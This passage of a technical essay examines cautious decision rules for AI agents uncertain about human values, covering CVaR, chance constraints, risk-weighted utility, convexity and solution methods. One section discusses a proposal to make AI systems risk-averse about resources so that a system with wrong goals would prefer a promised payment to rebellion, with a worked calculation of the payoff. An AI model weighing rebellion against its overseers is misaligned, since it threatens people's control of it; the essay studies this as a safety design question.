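Nested CVaR can't violate this version of the principle. In its dual form, CVaR is the lowest average score a plan can have under a permitted set of revised probabilities. If one plan has a higher expected score than another under every candidate, it has a higher average under all of those probabilities, so its lowest average is higher too. A nested chance constraint can't violate the principle either, because the better plan can't fall below the threshold under a candidate where the worse plan stays above it.

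A smaller fault of nested CVaR is that it can rate two plans equally when one is better under some candidate utility functions and worse under none, if the difference lies outside the tail. In MacAskill and Ord's example, Jane would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally but thinks that animal welfare might matter, so she should clearly choose the risotto. Giving the mean a small positive weight, as BROIL allows, produces that choice.

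But nested CVaR makes the diner's choice depend on whether her doubt is about facts or values, a distinction she can't draw. Suppose eating the chicken is worth 20 if it isn't a person and −100 if it is, the probability that it is a person is 0.1, and a vegetarian dish is worth 5. If her doubt is about facts, each candidate utility function averages over it and the chicken scores 8, which is more than 5, so she eats it. If her doubt is about values, the −100 belongs to a separate candidate and makes up the tail, so she chooses the vegetarian dish.

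Any cautious rule must either treat spread in scores differently depending on whether it comes from luck or from uncertainty about values, or sometimes reject a plan for one with a lower expected score under every candidate utility function. To see why, suppose a rule does neither. Any distribution of scores could come from luck alone, with the same odds under every candidate. If two plans both have distributions of this kind, the one with the higher mean is better under every candidate, so the rule must choose it. Because the rule depends only on the overall distribution of scores, it must also choose the plan with the higher mean when the spread comes from uncertainty about values. The rule therefore always maximizes expected utility.

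This objection is more serious than the appeal to continuity and independence, because both of its conditions are easy to accept. A designer who still wants extra caution should probably give up treating facts and values alike. The alternative is to accept plans that are worse in expectation under every candidate utility function, which is hard to defend to the person the agent works for. An AI system often has separate models of the world and of the reward, so it can usually tell facts from values, although an engineer could sometimes put the same question in either model.

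Uncertainty about values weakens another common argument for expected utility, which is that good and bad luck tend to cancel out in the long run. For example, a plan might gain 10 points with probability 0.9 and lose 50 with probability 0.1. An agent that repeats it 100 times with independent luck has about a 2% chance of an overall loss. If 0.1 is instead the probability that the agent has the wrong goal, all 100 repetitions fail together, and the agent has a 10% chance of losing 5000 points. Uncertainty about facts can have a similar effect, since a design fault in a fleet of aircraft could affect every flight.

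### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the fourth premise. On her theory, an agent needs a risk function r as well as probabilities and utilities. Order a plan's possible scores from the lowest, u₁, upwards, and let Pₖ be the probability of scoring at least uₖ. The plan's risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The agent counts the lowest score in full, then adds each successive improvement weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, such as r(p) = p², the agent gives proportionally less weight to less likely improvements.

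With r(p) = p², Bold scores −1000 + 0.97² × 1020 + 0.90² × 80 = 24.5, Moderate scores 46.1, and Cautious scores 5. The agent therefore chooses Moderate without needing a threshold.

CVaR is a special case of Buchak's theory in which r(p) is zero up to p = 1 − ε and then rises linearly to 1. At ε = 0.05, r(0.97) is 0.4 and r(0.90) is 0, which gives Bold a value of −1000 + 0.4 × 1020 = −592, as before. A defence of the theory may therefore also defend CVaR, but as a rather extreme attitude to risk, because an agent that maximises CVaR at ε = 0.05 gives no weight to an improvement unless its probability is above 0.95.

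Buchak regards attitudes to risk as strategies for getting what one wants. One person may think it better to guarantee something moderately good, and another to make something excellent possible. Critics reply that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can capture the preferences Buchak describes. Rachael Briggs argues that Buchak's theory takes away a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Buchak rejects both arguments, but accepts that they "highlight some costs".

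Her defence fits a person pursuing her own ends better than an AI system working for someone else, because it isn't obvious whose risk function the AI should use. Dietrich and Jabarian (2018), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, suggest an answer. They note that expected value takes its attitude to risks about facts from the candidate values but is always neutral to risks about values. They conditionally defend a theory that takes both attitudes from the candidate values. Under this theory, an agent confident that the right values are risk-averse would also be cautious about its uncertainty over values. A designer who simply sets ε to 0.05 imposes the kind of ad hoc attitude to risk that Dietrich and Jabarian want to avoid.

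### Absolute limits

Some moral theories forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, whatever the consequences. Almost any act carries some risk of killing someone, so these theories need a rule for risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the proposal that an act is permissible only if its probability of breaking the prohibition is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. This is a chance constraint, and it works better for a prohibition that is either broken or kept than for a loss that could be any size.

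One objection to chance constraints is that nothing seems to justify a threshold of 0.1% over 0.2% or 0.01%. Another is that several acts may each satisfy the constraint while their combination violates it. Defenders can avoid a threshold by ranking plans first by their probability of breaking the prohibition and using everything else only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI safety requires non-Archimedean utilities, which allow one consideration to take absolute priority over another. But an agent that strictly followed such a ranking would give up any benefit to reduce the probability of a violation by one in a billion.

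Ordinary expected utility can come close to an absolute prohibition without this result. Suppose that saving lives can never add more than 100 units of utility in total, and that killing an innocent person subtracts 1000. Killing someone for certain is then never justified, but a risk of up to 10% of doing so can be if it saves enough lives. The disadvantage is that utility must have an upper limit, and an agent near that limit becomes extremely risk-averse because it has almost nothing left to gain.

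Absolute prohibitions cause a further problem when only one improbable candidate utility function includes them. MacAskill and Ord imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should, but gives 1% probability to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected value of lying is then minus infinity. But he will also find it barely possible that failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong, so he cannot use expected value to choose between lying and not lying.

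They reply that infinite stakes cause the same problem when the uncertainty is about facts, for example when there is a small chance of an infinitely good heaven. They also suggest treating the absolutist theory as only a ranking of options, or making the two theories agree on how bad a lie is instead of on how good it is to save a life.

CVaR does not help with Doug's problem, because the tail it averages includes the infinite loss. It does keep an agent from chasing a tiny chance of an enormous gain, since such a gain has no effect on the tail. Under a chance constraint with ε = 0.05, a theory with 1% probability cannot rule out an act by itself, but the infinite loss re-enters the calculation if the agent then ranks the permitted acts by expected utility.

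A standard objection to ignoring small probabilities is that the result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Chance constraints avoid this objection because they add up the probabilities of all the candidate utility functions under which a plan fails, so splitting one candidate into ten similar ones does not change the total.

### Errors in the agent's beliefs and plans

Much of the practical case for caution comes from the suspicion that the agent's posterior or its planning is faulty, and has little to do with attitudes to risk.

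The right utility function may be missing from the list of candidates. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.02 to "none of these" and guesses that Bold would then score −1000 and Moderate 0. After it scales down the other probabilities, Bold's expected utility falls from 61.4 to 40.2 and Moderate's from 52.7 to 51.6, so an expected-utility agent chooses Moderate. This supports improving the posterior. A tail measure over the original candidates would not address the problem directly, because the missing function isn't among them. However, the agent has no real evidence for a score of −1000 under values it can't describe. A designer who distrusts such guesses could constrain the agent's actions instead of its utility, for example by restricting how much it may change its surroundings.

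Some errors are irreversible. Suppose the agent will learn in a year which candidate is right, and that nobody can undo Bold once it has begun. The agent could follow Cautious for the year and then switch to the best plan for the right candidate. This has an expected utility of 0.90 × 100 + 0.07 × 20 + 0.03 × 5 = 91.6, minus whatever the delay loses, compared with 61.4 for starting Bold now. Waiting therefore has the higher expected utility unless the delay loses more than about 30 points. To reach this result, the agent needs to include future learning in its plans, but it doesn't need a special aversion to risk. If a planner can't look ahead in this way, a constraint on irreversible acts is a reasonable substitute. If the agent will never learn anything more, a permanent loss is just a large loss, and the utility assigned to it should already include that.

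The agent also tends to overestimate the value of the plan it chooses, because errors that raise a plan's estimated value make the agent more likely to choose it. An accurate posterior would correct for this by pulling uncertain estimates towards what is typical for similar plans. CVaR has a partly similar effect, since it penalizes plans whose scores vary widely across the candidate utility functions. But it does so whether or not the estimates are too high, and it doesn't correct errors that all the candidates share. This argument therefore mainly supports improving the posterior, with a tail measure as a stopgap.

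### Fairness between sets of values

One argument for caution is that, even with a perfect posterior, maximising the average can sacrifice one plausible set of values almost completely if the others gain enough. Dietrich and Jabarian note in the 2021 version of their paper that uncertainty about values is formally comparable to the "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose between societies without knowing who they will be. John Harsanyi argued that such people would maximise average utility, while John Rawls argued that they would protect the worst-off. CVaR is a compromise between these views because it protects the worst-off ε share.

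This argument supports a nested tail measure and counts against a chance constraint, which allowed Bold by leaving out U3. Fairness also helps explain why tossing a coin to decide between two plans might be better than choosing either one, since the toss gives each set of values a chance.

The analogy is weak, though, if the candidates are rival hypotheses about what one person wants, because neglecting a wrong hypothesis harms nobody. The argument is much better when the probabilities are shares of a population, so that a candidate with probability 0.03 describes what 3% of users want.

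### Which attitude to risk should an AI agent have?

People's attitudes to risk vary a good deal. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and between 6% and 15% were risk-seeking. They compare designing an AI agent as a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk with designing it as an off-the-shelf tool for which the developer sets the attitude. Users choose off-the-shelf tools from a menu, much as savers choose between conservative, moderate and aggressive pension funds.

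One argument for the off-the-shelf tool is that different methods of measuring one person's attitude to risk give inconsistent results. Another is that some users would choose recklessly. A developer could publish each tool's record. For a travel assistant, this might include the percentage of flights its users missed and how long they waited in airports.

An agent may be uncertain about a user's attitude to risk, so its candidate utility functions should represent that attitude as far as a utility function can. If the agent can't tell whether a user is risk-neutral or risk-averse about money, it should include a candidate for each. Neither candidate determines how the agent should act while it is unsure which is right.

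Under Buchak's Risk Principle, someone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Her example is a driver who discovers that the seatbelts in the back of a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without seatbelts, but not to repair them first and arrive late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains, as an over-cautious financial planner does to a client. They also argue that treating losses as more important already assumes strong risk aversion, so the principle can't be a neutral starting point. This seems right for ordinary investments, but the seatbelt example is persuasive partly because the possible harm is death and the passengers can be asked. An AI agent can often ask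 its user too. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, the agent could tell the user how likely that result was and ask whether the user still wants it to take such risks.

Researchers have begun to measure existing AI systems' attitudes to risk. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes test items in which an AI agent must choose between a safe branch of a task with a known, moderate value and a branch with a higher expected value that could lead to large losses. These items test caution about outcomes when the goal is given, so an agent could choose the safe branch every time and still act with complete confidence on a mistaken view of what its user wants.

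Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends another kind of caution, which is to train AI systems so that resources such as money and computing power have diminishing marginal utility for them. Such a system would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. This is meant to make rebellion unattractive to a system that turns out to have the wrong goals, because it would value a modest payment nearly as much as control of everything.

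In the proposal's main example, the utility of wealth w in dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

which never exceeds 1. Suppose the system thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.50, and that people would keep a promise to pay it with probability 0.51. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, since 0.51 × u(394) is slightly more than 0.50. A system whose utility was proportional to its resources would want more than half the universe. There is also such a thing as too much risk aversion, because an extremely risk-averse system would rather steal $10 with near certainty than work for a larger but less certain payment.

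This proposal fits within expected utility theory. The system averages a single curved utility function in the ordinary way, so it satisfies continuity and independence. Forethought explicitly prefers this to rank-dependent theories such as Buchak's. The system is also cautious about its own resources, not about its uncertainty over human values. A system trained this way could therefore still choose Bold for its user. Conversely, a system that used CVaR across candidate utility functions could still gamble freely with money.

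## Non-convexity and the computation of a plan

After choosing a cautious rule, a designer still needs an agent that can find a good plan under it. The agent can score every plan if there are only three, but a task with 20 states and four actions has about a trillion plans that assign one action to each state. The agent therefore usually starts from one plan and keeps improving it. Whether this leads to the best plan depends mainly on convexity.

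A set of plans is convex if it contains every mixture of any two plans in it. To follow a mixture, the agent tosses a coin, possibly weighted, at the start and carries out one plan or the other. BROIL optimises occupancy frequencies, and in those terms the mixtures of two plans lie on the straight line between them. A mixture's expected score under each candidate utility function is the weighted average of the two plans' scores. If the permitted plans form a convex set, and a mixture's objective value is never below the weighted average of its parts' values, then a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall.

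### How a chance constraint breaks convexity

Suppose candidates H1 and H2 each have a probability of 0.04, the threshold is 0, and ε is 0.05. Plan A scores −10 if H1 is right and 2 otherwise. Plan B scores −10 if H2 is right and 2 otherwise.

| Plan | H1 (0.04) | H2 (0.04) | Otherwise (0.92) | Probability of scoring below 0 | CVaR, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | −7.6 |
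| B | 2 | −10 | 2 | 0.04 | −7.6 |
| Half A, half B | −4 | −4 | 2 | 0.08 | −4 |

A and B both satisfy the nested chance constraint, but a 50/50 mixture of them does not. The constraint lets the agent disregard H1 or H2 but not both, and the mixture falls short under both. The mixture does better than A or B on CVaR, the average over the worst 5%, because its failures are milder.

The permitted mixtures of A and B form two separate pieces. A mixture scores at least 0 under H1 only if A's share is at most one sixth, and at least 0 under H2 only if A's share is at least five sixths. Any mixture in between scores below 0 under both.

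Now suppose that B scores 5 instead of 2 when H2 is wrong, which raises its expected utility to 4.4, compared with 1.52 for A. A planner that starts from A can improve its plan by shifting towards B, but it has to stop when A's share falls to five sixths, because any further shift would make the plan fail under H2 as well as H1. The plan then has an expected utility of 2.0 and is a local optimum, since no small permitted change improves it. To reach B, the planner would have to jump across the forbidden mixtures.

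Trying several starting points would solve this example, but the number of pieces can grow quickly. Each set of candidates that the agent may disregard gives a piece containing the plans that meet the threshold under all the other candidates. With 100 equally probable candidates and ε = 0.05, there are about 75 million ways to choose the five to disregard.

Pooled application avoids this problem because a mixture's failure probability is then the average of its parts' failure probabilities. The fair coin toss between A and B fails with probability 0.04. But the agent needs a memory. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), the constraint covers the total cost of a whole trajectory, so the plan may depend on a summary of the trajectory as well as on the current state. An agent with several candidate utility functions would need a running total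 under each. If it rounded each total to one of 100 levels, three candidates would multiply the number of states by a million.

### Planning with uncertain rewards

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied nested application directly. In one version of their problem, the agent knows how the world works but has only a probability distribution over R, the list of rewards for every state and action. It looks for the plan with the highest value at risk, which is Kataoka's rule:

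maximise y, subject to P(R·u ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε,

where u is the plan's list of occupancy frequencies and must satisfy the usual balance equations. According to the survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions. This means that no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, unless P = NP. It is a statement about the hardest instances, and many practical ones may be manageable.

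The problem becomes much easier if the rewards are Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A plan's expected return R·u is then normally distributed too, and the problem, as Ruan and colleagues write it out, is to

maximise μ·u − Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)·‖Σ^(1/2) u‖,

subject to the same balance equations. The norm ‖Σ^(1/2) u‖ equals √(uᵀΣu), the standard deviation of the plan's return across the posterior. At ε = 0.05 its multiplier is 1.645, so this is the earlier formula μ − 1.645σ, with σ now written as a function of the plan. A problem of this form is a second-order cone program, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

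The penalty makes the agent spread its time among states whose rewards are uncertain for different reasons, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a plan makes ten visits to states whose rewards each have a standard deviation of 1. The penalty is 16.4 if all ten visits are to the same state, but only 5.2 if they are to ten different states with independent errors. The covariances in Σ record which errors are shared. If an engineer sets them to zero, the agent will treat visits to different states as a hedge even when their errors are shared.

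The program is convex only if ε is at most one half. A mixture's standard deviation is at most the average of its parts' standard deviations, so subtracting a positive multiple of it keeps the problem convex. If ε is above one half, Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus for uncertainty, which brings back local optima. This restriction matters little, since few designers would accept a failure probability above 50%.

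*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that the cone program extends to elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian and some distributions with fatter tails. This extension does not cover a posterior like the one in the running example.

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, point out that a planner needs both convexity and a way to calculate the failure probability, and they call this combination a "rare commodity". For example, if the rewards are independent and each is uniform within a known range, the permitted plans form a convex set for ε below one half, but no efficient algorithm can calculate the failure probability to high precision unless P = NP. Sampling can still give rough estimates.

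An engineer might prefer a deterministic plan to a randomised one because it is easier to test and explain, but it is harder to compute. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) consider a worst-case model in which only a limited number of states can differ from the planner's estimates. When only the rewards are uncertain, an efficient algorithm finds the best randomised plan, but they show that finding the best deterministic plan is NP-hard even if only one terminal reward can differ.

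### Choosing which candidates to disregard

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (2019) reviews three general workarounds: sample average approximation, the scenario approach and convex approximation. Sample average approximation stays closest to the original constraint. It replaces the posterior with N sampled candidates and requires the plan to meet the threshold under enough of them.

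A planner can write this requirement exactly by adding a yes-or-no variable zᵢ for each candidate. An introductory chapter from PUC-Rio, which shares the title *Chance-Constrained Programming* with Charnes and Cooper's paper, gives the general form. For reward functions Rᵢ it becomes

Rᵢ·u ≥ t − M·zᵢ for every i, with Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ ≤ ε and each zᵢ equal to 0 or 1,

where M is at least as large as any possible shortfall. Setting zᵢ to 1 switches off the requirement for candidate i and uses up pᵢ of the permitted probability. In the running example, switching off U3 uses up 0.03.

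This is a mixed-integer linear program. A solver typically starts by letting each zᵢ be a fraction, which gives an easy linear program, and then branches into cases where particular variables are 0 or 1. The fractional version can be very loose. A candidate with a shortfall of d needs only zᵢ = d/M, so the constraint merely limits the average shortfall to εM. With M = 1000 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 50. Moderate has an average shortfall of 1.3, so it satisfies the fractional constraint although it violates the exact one. This looseness forces the solver to branch a lot, and in bad cases its running time grows exponentially with the number of candidates.

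The result is exact for the sampled candidates but approximate for a posterior with more candidates than the sample. Luedtke and Ahmed estimate how many samples a planner needs to be confident that a plan satisfying the sampled constraint also satisfies the true one.

The chapter from PUC-Rio also notes that the permitted set becomes convex again if ε is smaller than the smallest candidate's probability. The plan must then meet the threshold under every candidate. For N equally probable samples, this happens when ε is below 1/N.

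The planner can also avoid the yes-or-no variables by deciding in advance which candidates to ignore. It fixes a set of candidates with a total probability of at least 1 − ε, then looks for the plan with the best worst-case score over that set. By Simeone's result, a plan's worst score over the set is never above its value at risk, but a poorly shaped set can make that score much too low. Suppose ten reward weights have a Gaussian posterior and the planner uses the ellipsoid around the mean that contains 95% of the probability. The penalty is then 4.28 times the plan's standard deviation instead of 1.645 times, because the ellipsoid protects against errors in all ten directions, including many that hardly affect the plan.

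*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the shape of the uncertainty set matters when the uncertainty is about how the world works. In its example, an action leads to one of three outcomes worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, with uncertain probabilities, so the expected return depends only on how probable the bad outcome is. The paper compares two sets of about the same size, each containing at least 80% of the posterior. The standard set guarantees a return of only −0.06, while a set that is narrow in the direction that affects the return guarantees 0.16.

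### The scenario approach

In the scenario approach, the planner draws N candidates from the posterior and requires the plan to meet the threshold under every one of them. With sampled reward functions, this adds one linear constraint Rᵢ·u ≥ t for each sample, so the whole problem is a linear program. Calafiore and Campi, in *A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs*, prove that the plan satisfies the true chance constraint with confidence 1 − β if

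N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2n + (2n/ε) ln(2/ε),

where n is the number of variables that the planner can choose freely.

The proof relies on convexity. In a convex problem with n variables, some n of the sampled constraints determine the solution, and the planner could drop the rest without changing it. If the solution failed with a probability above ε, the probability that it met the other N − n constraints would be below (1 − ε)^(N − n). Multiplying this by the number of ways to choose n samples from N bounds the probability of getting such a solution, and the formula makes N large enough for that bound to be at most β.

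With ten variables, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the formula requires 11,999 samples, compared with a million under the earlier bound. Reducing β to 0.00001 adds fewer than a thousand samples, while reducing ε to 0.001 instead raises the total to 165,854.

A realistic plan has far more than ten variables. A grid with 3,600 states and four actions has 14,400 occupancy frequencies, and the balance equations leave 10,800 of them free. At ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the planner would need about 1.6 million sampled reward functions. But if every reward function is a weighted sum of the same ten features, a plan's scores depend only on its ten expected feature totals. The planner can then treat those totals as the variables and needs only 1,772 samples. The scenario approach is therefore practical when the agent describes its uncertainty about values with a few features.

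The guarantee is usually very conservative because the plan has to meet the threshold under every sample, not just 95% or 99% of them. Calafiore and Campi tested the method by designing a controller for an uncertain system with a permitted failure probability of 1%. The tighter version of the formula required 5,170 samples, and the resulting design failed in about 0.001% of cases. In an investment problem with ε = 0.05, Nemirovski and Shapiro found that the theory required 14,684 samples, but 550 gave the best result when they tuned the number by trial and error.

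When an agent is uncertain about values, the scenario approach nearly restores the worst-case rule. In the running example, a few hundred draws would almost certainly include U3, so the planner could no longer ignore it. With a threshold of 0, the best remaining plan follows Moderate 20% of the time and Cautious the rest, and its expected utility is 14.5, compared with 61.4 for Bold. Here the extra caution prevents a catastrophe that the exact constraint allows. In the example with A and B, however, the scenario approach permits no plan once the sample includes both H1 and H2, although A and B each satisfy the chance constraint.

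Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extend the theory to non-convex decisions. They assess the guarantee after finding a solution rather than fixing it in advance, and do so by counting how many samples are needed to reproduce that solution. A complicated plan that depends on only a few sampled reward functions can therefore have a much better guarantee than its number of variables would suggest.

### Convex approximations

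A chance constraint is hard to optimise under because it counts every failure as 1 and every success as 0, with a jump at the threshold. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace this count with a convex function that is never below it. If the average of that function is at most ε, the failure probability is also at most ε.

The lowest functions they can use are flat at zero and then rise in a straight line. Write V for a plan's expected score under a randomly drawn candidate. For any s > 0,

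P(V < t) ≤ E[max(0, 1 + (t − V)/s)].

The right-hand side is at most ε for some s exactly when the plan's CVaR is at least t. CVaR is therefore the least conservative approximation this method can produce.

The Bernstein approximation uses an exponential function instead. It requires that, for some s > 0,

−s log E[exp(−V/s)] ≥ t + s log(1/ε).

The left-hand side is the entropic risk measure that Hahami and colleagues apply to uncertain rewards, so the approximation requires a plan's entropic value to exceed the threshold by a margin that grows as ε shrinks.

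If scores are normally distributed, we can calculate exactly how much caution each approximation adds at ε = 0.05. The last row in the table uses the multiplier √((1 − ε)/ε), which holds for any distribution with the given mean and variance. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Flexibility Planning for Integrated Energy System* (2021) reports that this multiplier makes the constraint two to five times tighter than the Gaussian version, depending on ε.

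| Constraint | Standard deviations between the mean and the threshold | Actual failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.645 | 5% |
| CVaR | 2.06 | 2.0% |
| Bernstein | 2.45 | 0.7% |
| Mean and variance only | 4.36 | below 0.001% |

A designer can recover some of the lost performance by loosening ε. Nemirovski and Shapiro suggest solving the approximate problem, measuring the actual failure rate by simulation, and adjusting ε until that rate is about right. In their investment problem, with a true limit of 0.05, the best ε for the Bernstein approximation was 0.3. This is close to the value of about 0.26 that would give a margin of exactly 1.645 under a normal distribution. The corresponding value for CVaR is about 0.125. After this tuning, however, the guarantee depends on the simulation instead of the proof.

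The approximations can be much more conservative than the chance constraint when failures are rare but severe. In the example with A and B, no mixture has a CVaR above −4, so a CVaR floor of 0 rules out every plan, although the chance constraint allows both A and B. In the running example, the same floor allows at most 24% Moderate with the rest Cautious, for an expected utility of 16.4. But the chance constraint achieves a higher expected utility only by allowing Bold, so a designer who cares about the size of failures should not regard CVaR as an inferior substitute.

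The Bernstein approximation is most useful when ε is very small. With ε = 0.001 and a confidence of 99.99%, the scenario approach would need 1,259,771 samples for the investment problem. The Bernstein version was no larger than before, and its plan still earned a profit of 0.0445, while the worst-case plan earned nothing. The method assumes that the random quantities are independent and have known distributions. These assumptions are a poor fit for reward weights learned from the same person's behaviour. An agent with a finite list of candidates can calculate the exponential average directly without these assumptions, but CVaR is then just as easy to calculate and less conservative.

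Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe Chen and Bowling's k-of-N method, which *Learning to Be Cautious* later used. Chen and Bowling treat planning as a game against an opponent who picks the k worst of N sampled worlds. A standard algorithm for such games finds a nearly optimal plan for almost any kind of posterior, but halving the permitted error takes about four times as many iterations.

### Gradient methods

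Most of the methods so far need a list of states, which is impractical for large problems. An agent can instead adjust the parameters of a neural network that chooses its actions. But the occupancy frequencies depend nonlinearly on these parameters, so this approach loses the main benefit of convexity, and even a CVaR objective can have local optima. This is one reason the policy-gradient version of BROIL is not guaranteed to find the plan that the linear program would find.

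Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, give gradient methods for both chance constraints and CVaR constraints. The agent maximises its expected utility minus λ times the amount by which it violates the constraint. It runs its plan, adjusts the parameters to improve this objective, and raises λ if the plan still violates the constraint. Some of their algorithms add the running total of costs to the state to track the constraint during a run. Chow and colleagues prove that the methods converge, but only to locally optimal plans.

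Their constraints cover luck under one known cost function. A designer could extend the method to pooled application by drawing a new candidate utility function for each run. The method works much less well for nested chance constraints. In the first example, the failure probability stays at 0.08 as A's share moves from just above one sixth to just below five sixths, so its gradient is zero and can't guide the search. CVaR changes over that range, so an optimizer can follow its gradient.

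For a fixed λ, a chance-constrained agent faces Arzac's fixed penalty for each failure, but the best plan for a given failure probability may not be optimal under any such penalty. The method may then alternate between a plan that is too cautious and one that is too risky. Randomising between the two solves the problem in pooled application, because failure probabilities then average.

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) combines learning with linear programming to limit the probability that an agent ever enters a failure state, such as the destruction of a robot. At each step, the algorithm builds a tree of possible futures and uses a learned predictor to estimate the payoff and risk beyond the tree. A small linear program then chooses action probabilities that maximise the payoff while keeping the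 estimated risk below the limit. The method worked on problems with about 6.5 million states, while an earlier method with formal guarantees had reached 752. The newer method has no formal guarantee, because the predictor may underestimate the risk.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows utility functions that are not sums of rewards. Utility can be any sufficiently smooth function of the occupancy frequencies, including one that rewards an agent for exploring widely. The agent trains against an adversary that picks the least favourable utility function from a set. This worst-case rule ignores probabilities within the set, although a designer could choose a set with probability 1 − ε. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning is a special case, in which the adversary picks the value of λ for each constraint.

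If the adversary always has a single best choice that changes smoothly with the plan, alternating between improving the plan and updating the adversary converges. If it has several good choices, a tiny change in the plan can make it switch between them, and training may cycle without converging. Liu and colleagues give a realistic case in which the features that define utility change after training, as when a traffic system trained on average speed is judged on commuting time. Their remedy is to penalise both sides for moving far from their previous positions and to look one step ahead before each update.

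With this change they prove that the method converges to a stationary point, where neither side can gain from a small change, assuming that the updates point broadly towards at least one solution. Such a point may be far from the best plan. They obtain a global guarantee only in the smoother case, for small problems in which the planner knows how the world works and optimises the occupancy frequencies directly. Their language-model experiment used a model with 70 million parameters and tested whether training converged, so it gives little indication of how good the plans would be in a large system.

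## Bounds on harm when the agent's beliefs may be wrong

A chance constraint at ε = 0.05 limits the failure probability that the agent calculates from its posterior. If the posterior is wrong, the agent can satisfy the constraint and still fail much more than 5% of the time.

### Faults in the posterior

The agent may have the right utility function on its list of candidates but assign it the wrong probability. In the earlier example of a person who twice picked the same route, the agent assumed that β, the person's reliability, was 1, and concluded that candidate A was 98% probable. If β is actually 0.5, the same two choices support a probability of only 88%. For a plan that fails under candidate B, the agent would then calculate a failure probability of 2% when it should be 12%.

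The right candidate may also be missing from the list. Its probability is then zero, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayesian updating multiplies that zero by a likelihood.

Or the agent may start from a sensible prior and likelihood but calculate the posterior badly, for instance from too few samples. Bajgar and colleagues found this kind of error in the overconfident earlier method they tested. More computation reduces this error but doesn't help with the other two, because even an exact calculation gives the wrong posterior if β is wrong.

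A natural check on the probabilities is calibration, which means that things given a probability of 3% happen 3% of the time. Simeone points out that a calibrated predictor can still be uninformative. Suppose 3% of an assistant's users have the utility function U3, and the assistant gives U3 a probability of 0.03 for every user. The assistant is perfectly calibrated, and a 5% constraint allows it to follow Bold for all of them. It then fails 3% of its users, although a better-informed assistant could have identified many of them in advance. Checking calibration also requires many cases in which somebody eventually learns the answer, and there is only one case if there is only one correct utility function to find.

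### Robust chance constraints

One response to wrong probabilities is to require the constraint to hold for every distribution close to the posterior. Planners call this a distributionally robust chance constraint. In nested application it is

Σᵢ qᵢ · 1[Vᵢ(π) < t] ≤ ε for every distribution q with D(q, p) ≤ θ,

where p is the posterior, D is a measure of distance between distributions, and θ is the radius within which the agent distrusts its posterior.

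The simplest distance is the variation distance, which adds up the absolute changes in probability. Moving 0.02 of probability from U1 to U3 changes two entries by 0.02 each, so the distance is 0.04. An adversary with radius θ can therefore raise the failure probability by at most θ/2. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* proves that, when the reference distribution is normal, the robust constraint is the ordinary one with ε − θ/2 in place of ε. The same reasoning applies to a finite list of candidates. In the running example, Bold fails with probability 0.03, so it satisfies a 5% constraint only if θ is at most 0.04.

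This version also gives some protection against a missing candidate. If the right utility function should have a probability of 0.02 but isn't on the list, including it would raise a plan's failure probability by at most 0.02. This bound holds however low the plan scores under the missing function, because a chance constraint depends only on the probability of failure, not its severity. CVaR gives no such protection, since that score could be arbitrarily low.

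A set based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, by contrast, never includes a missing candidate, because the divergence becomes infinite if q gives probability to something that p rules out. Such a set can still be strict about the listed candidates, since at ε = 0.05 a radius of only 0.01 has the same effect as halving ε.

Ruan and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Moving probability between similar reward functions adds little to this distance, so the set includes distributions that give some probability to reward functions the agent overlooked, if these resemble ones it considered. The reference distribution is elliptical, a family that includes the normal distribution, and distances are measured relative to its covariance. Ruan and colleagues prove that, under these conditions,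 the robust constraint is equivalent to the ordinary chance constraint with a stricter ε.

The normal case shows why. Suppose the threshold lies η standard deviations below a plan's mean score, with η greater than 1.645, so the plan fails less than 5% of the time. To raise the failure probability to 5%, an adversary would move the scores just above the threshold down to it, starting with the nearest. The average distance moved is

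η(Φ(η) − 0.95) − (φ(1.645) − φ(η)),

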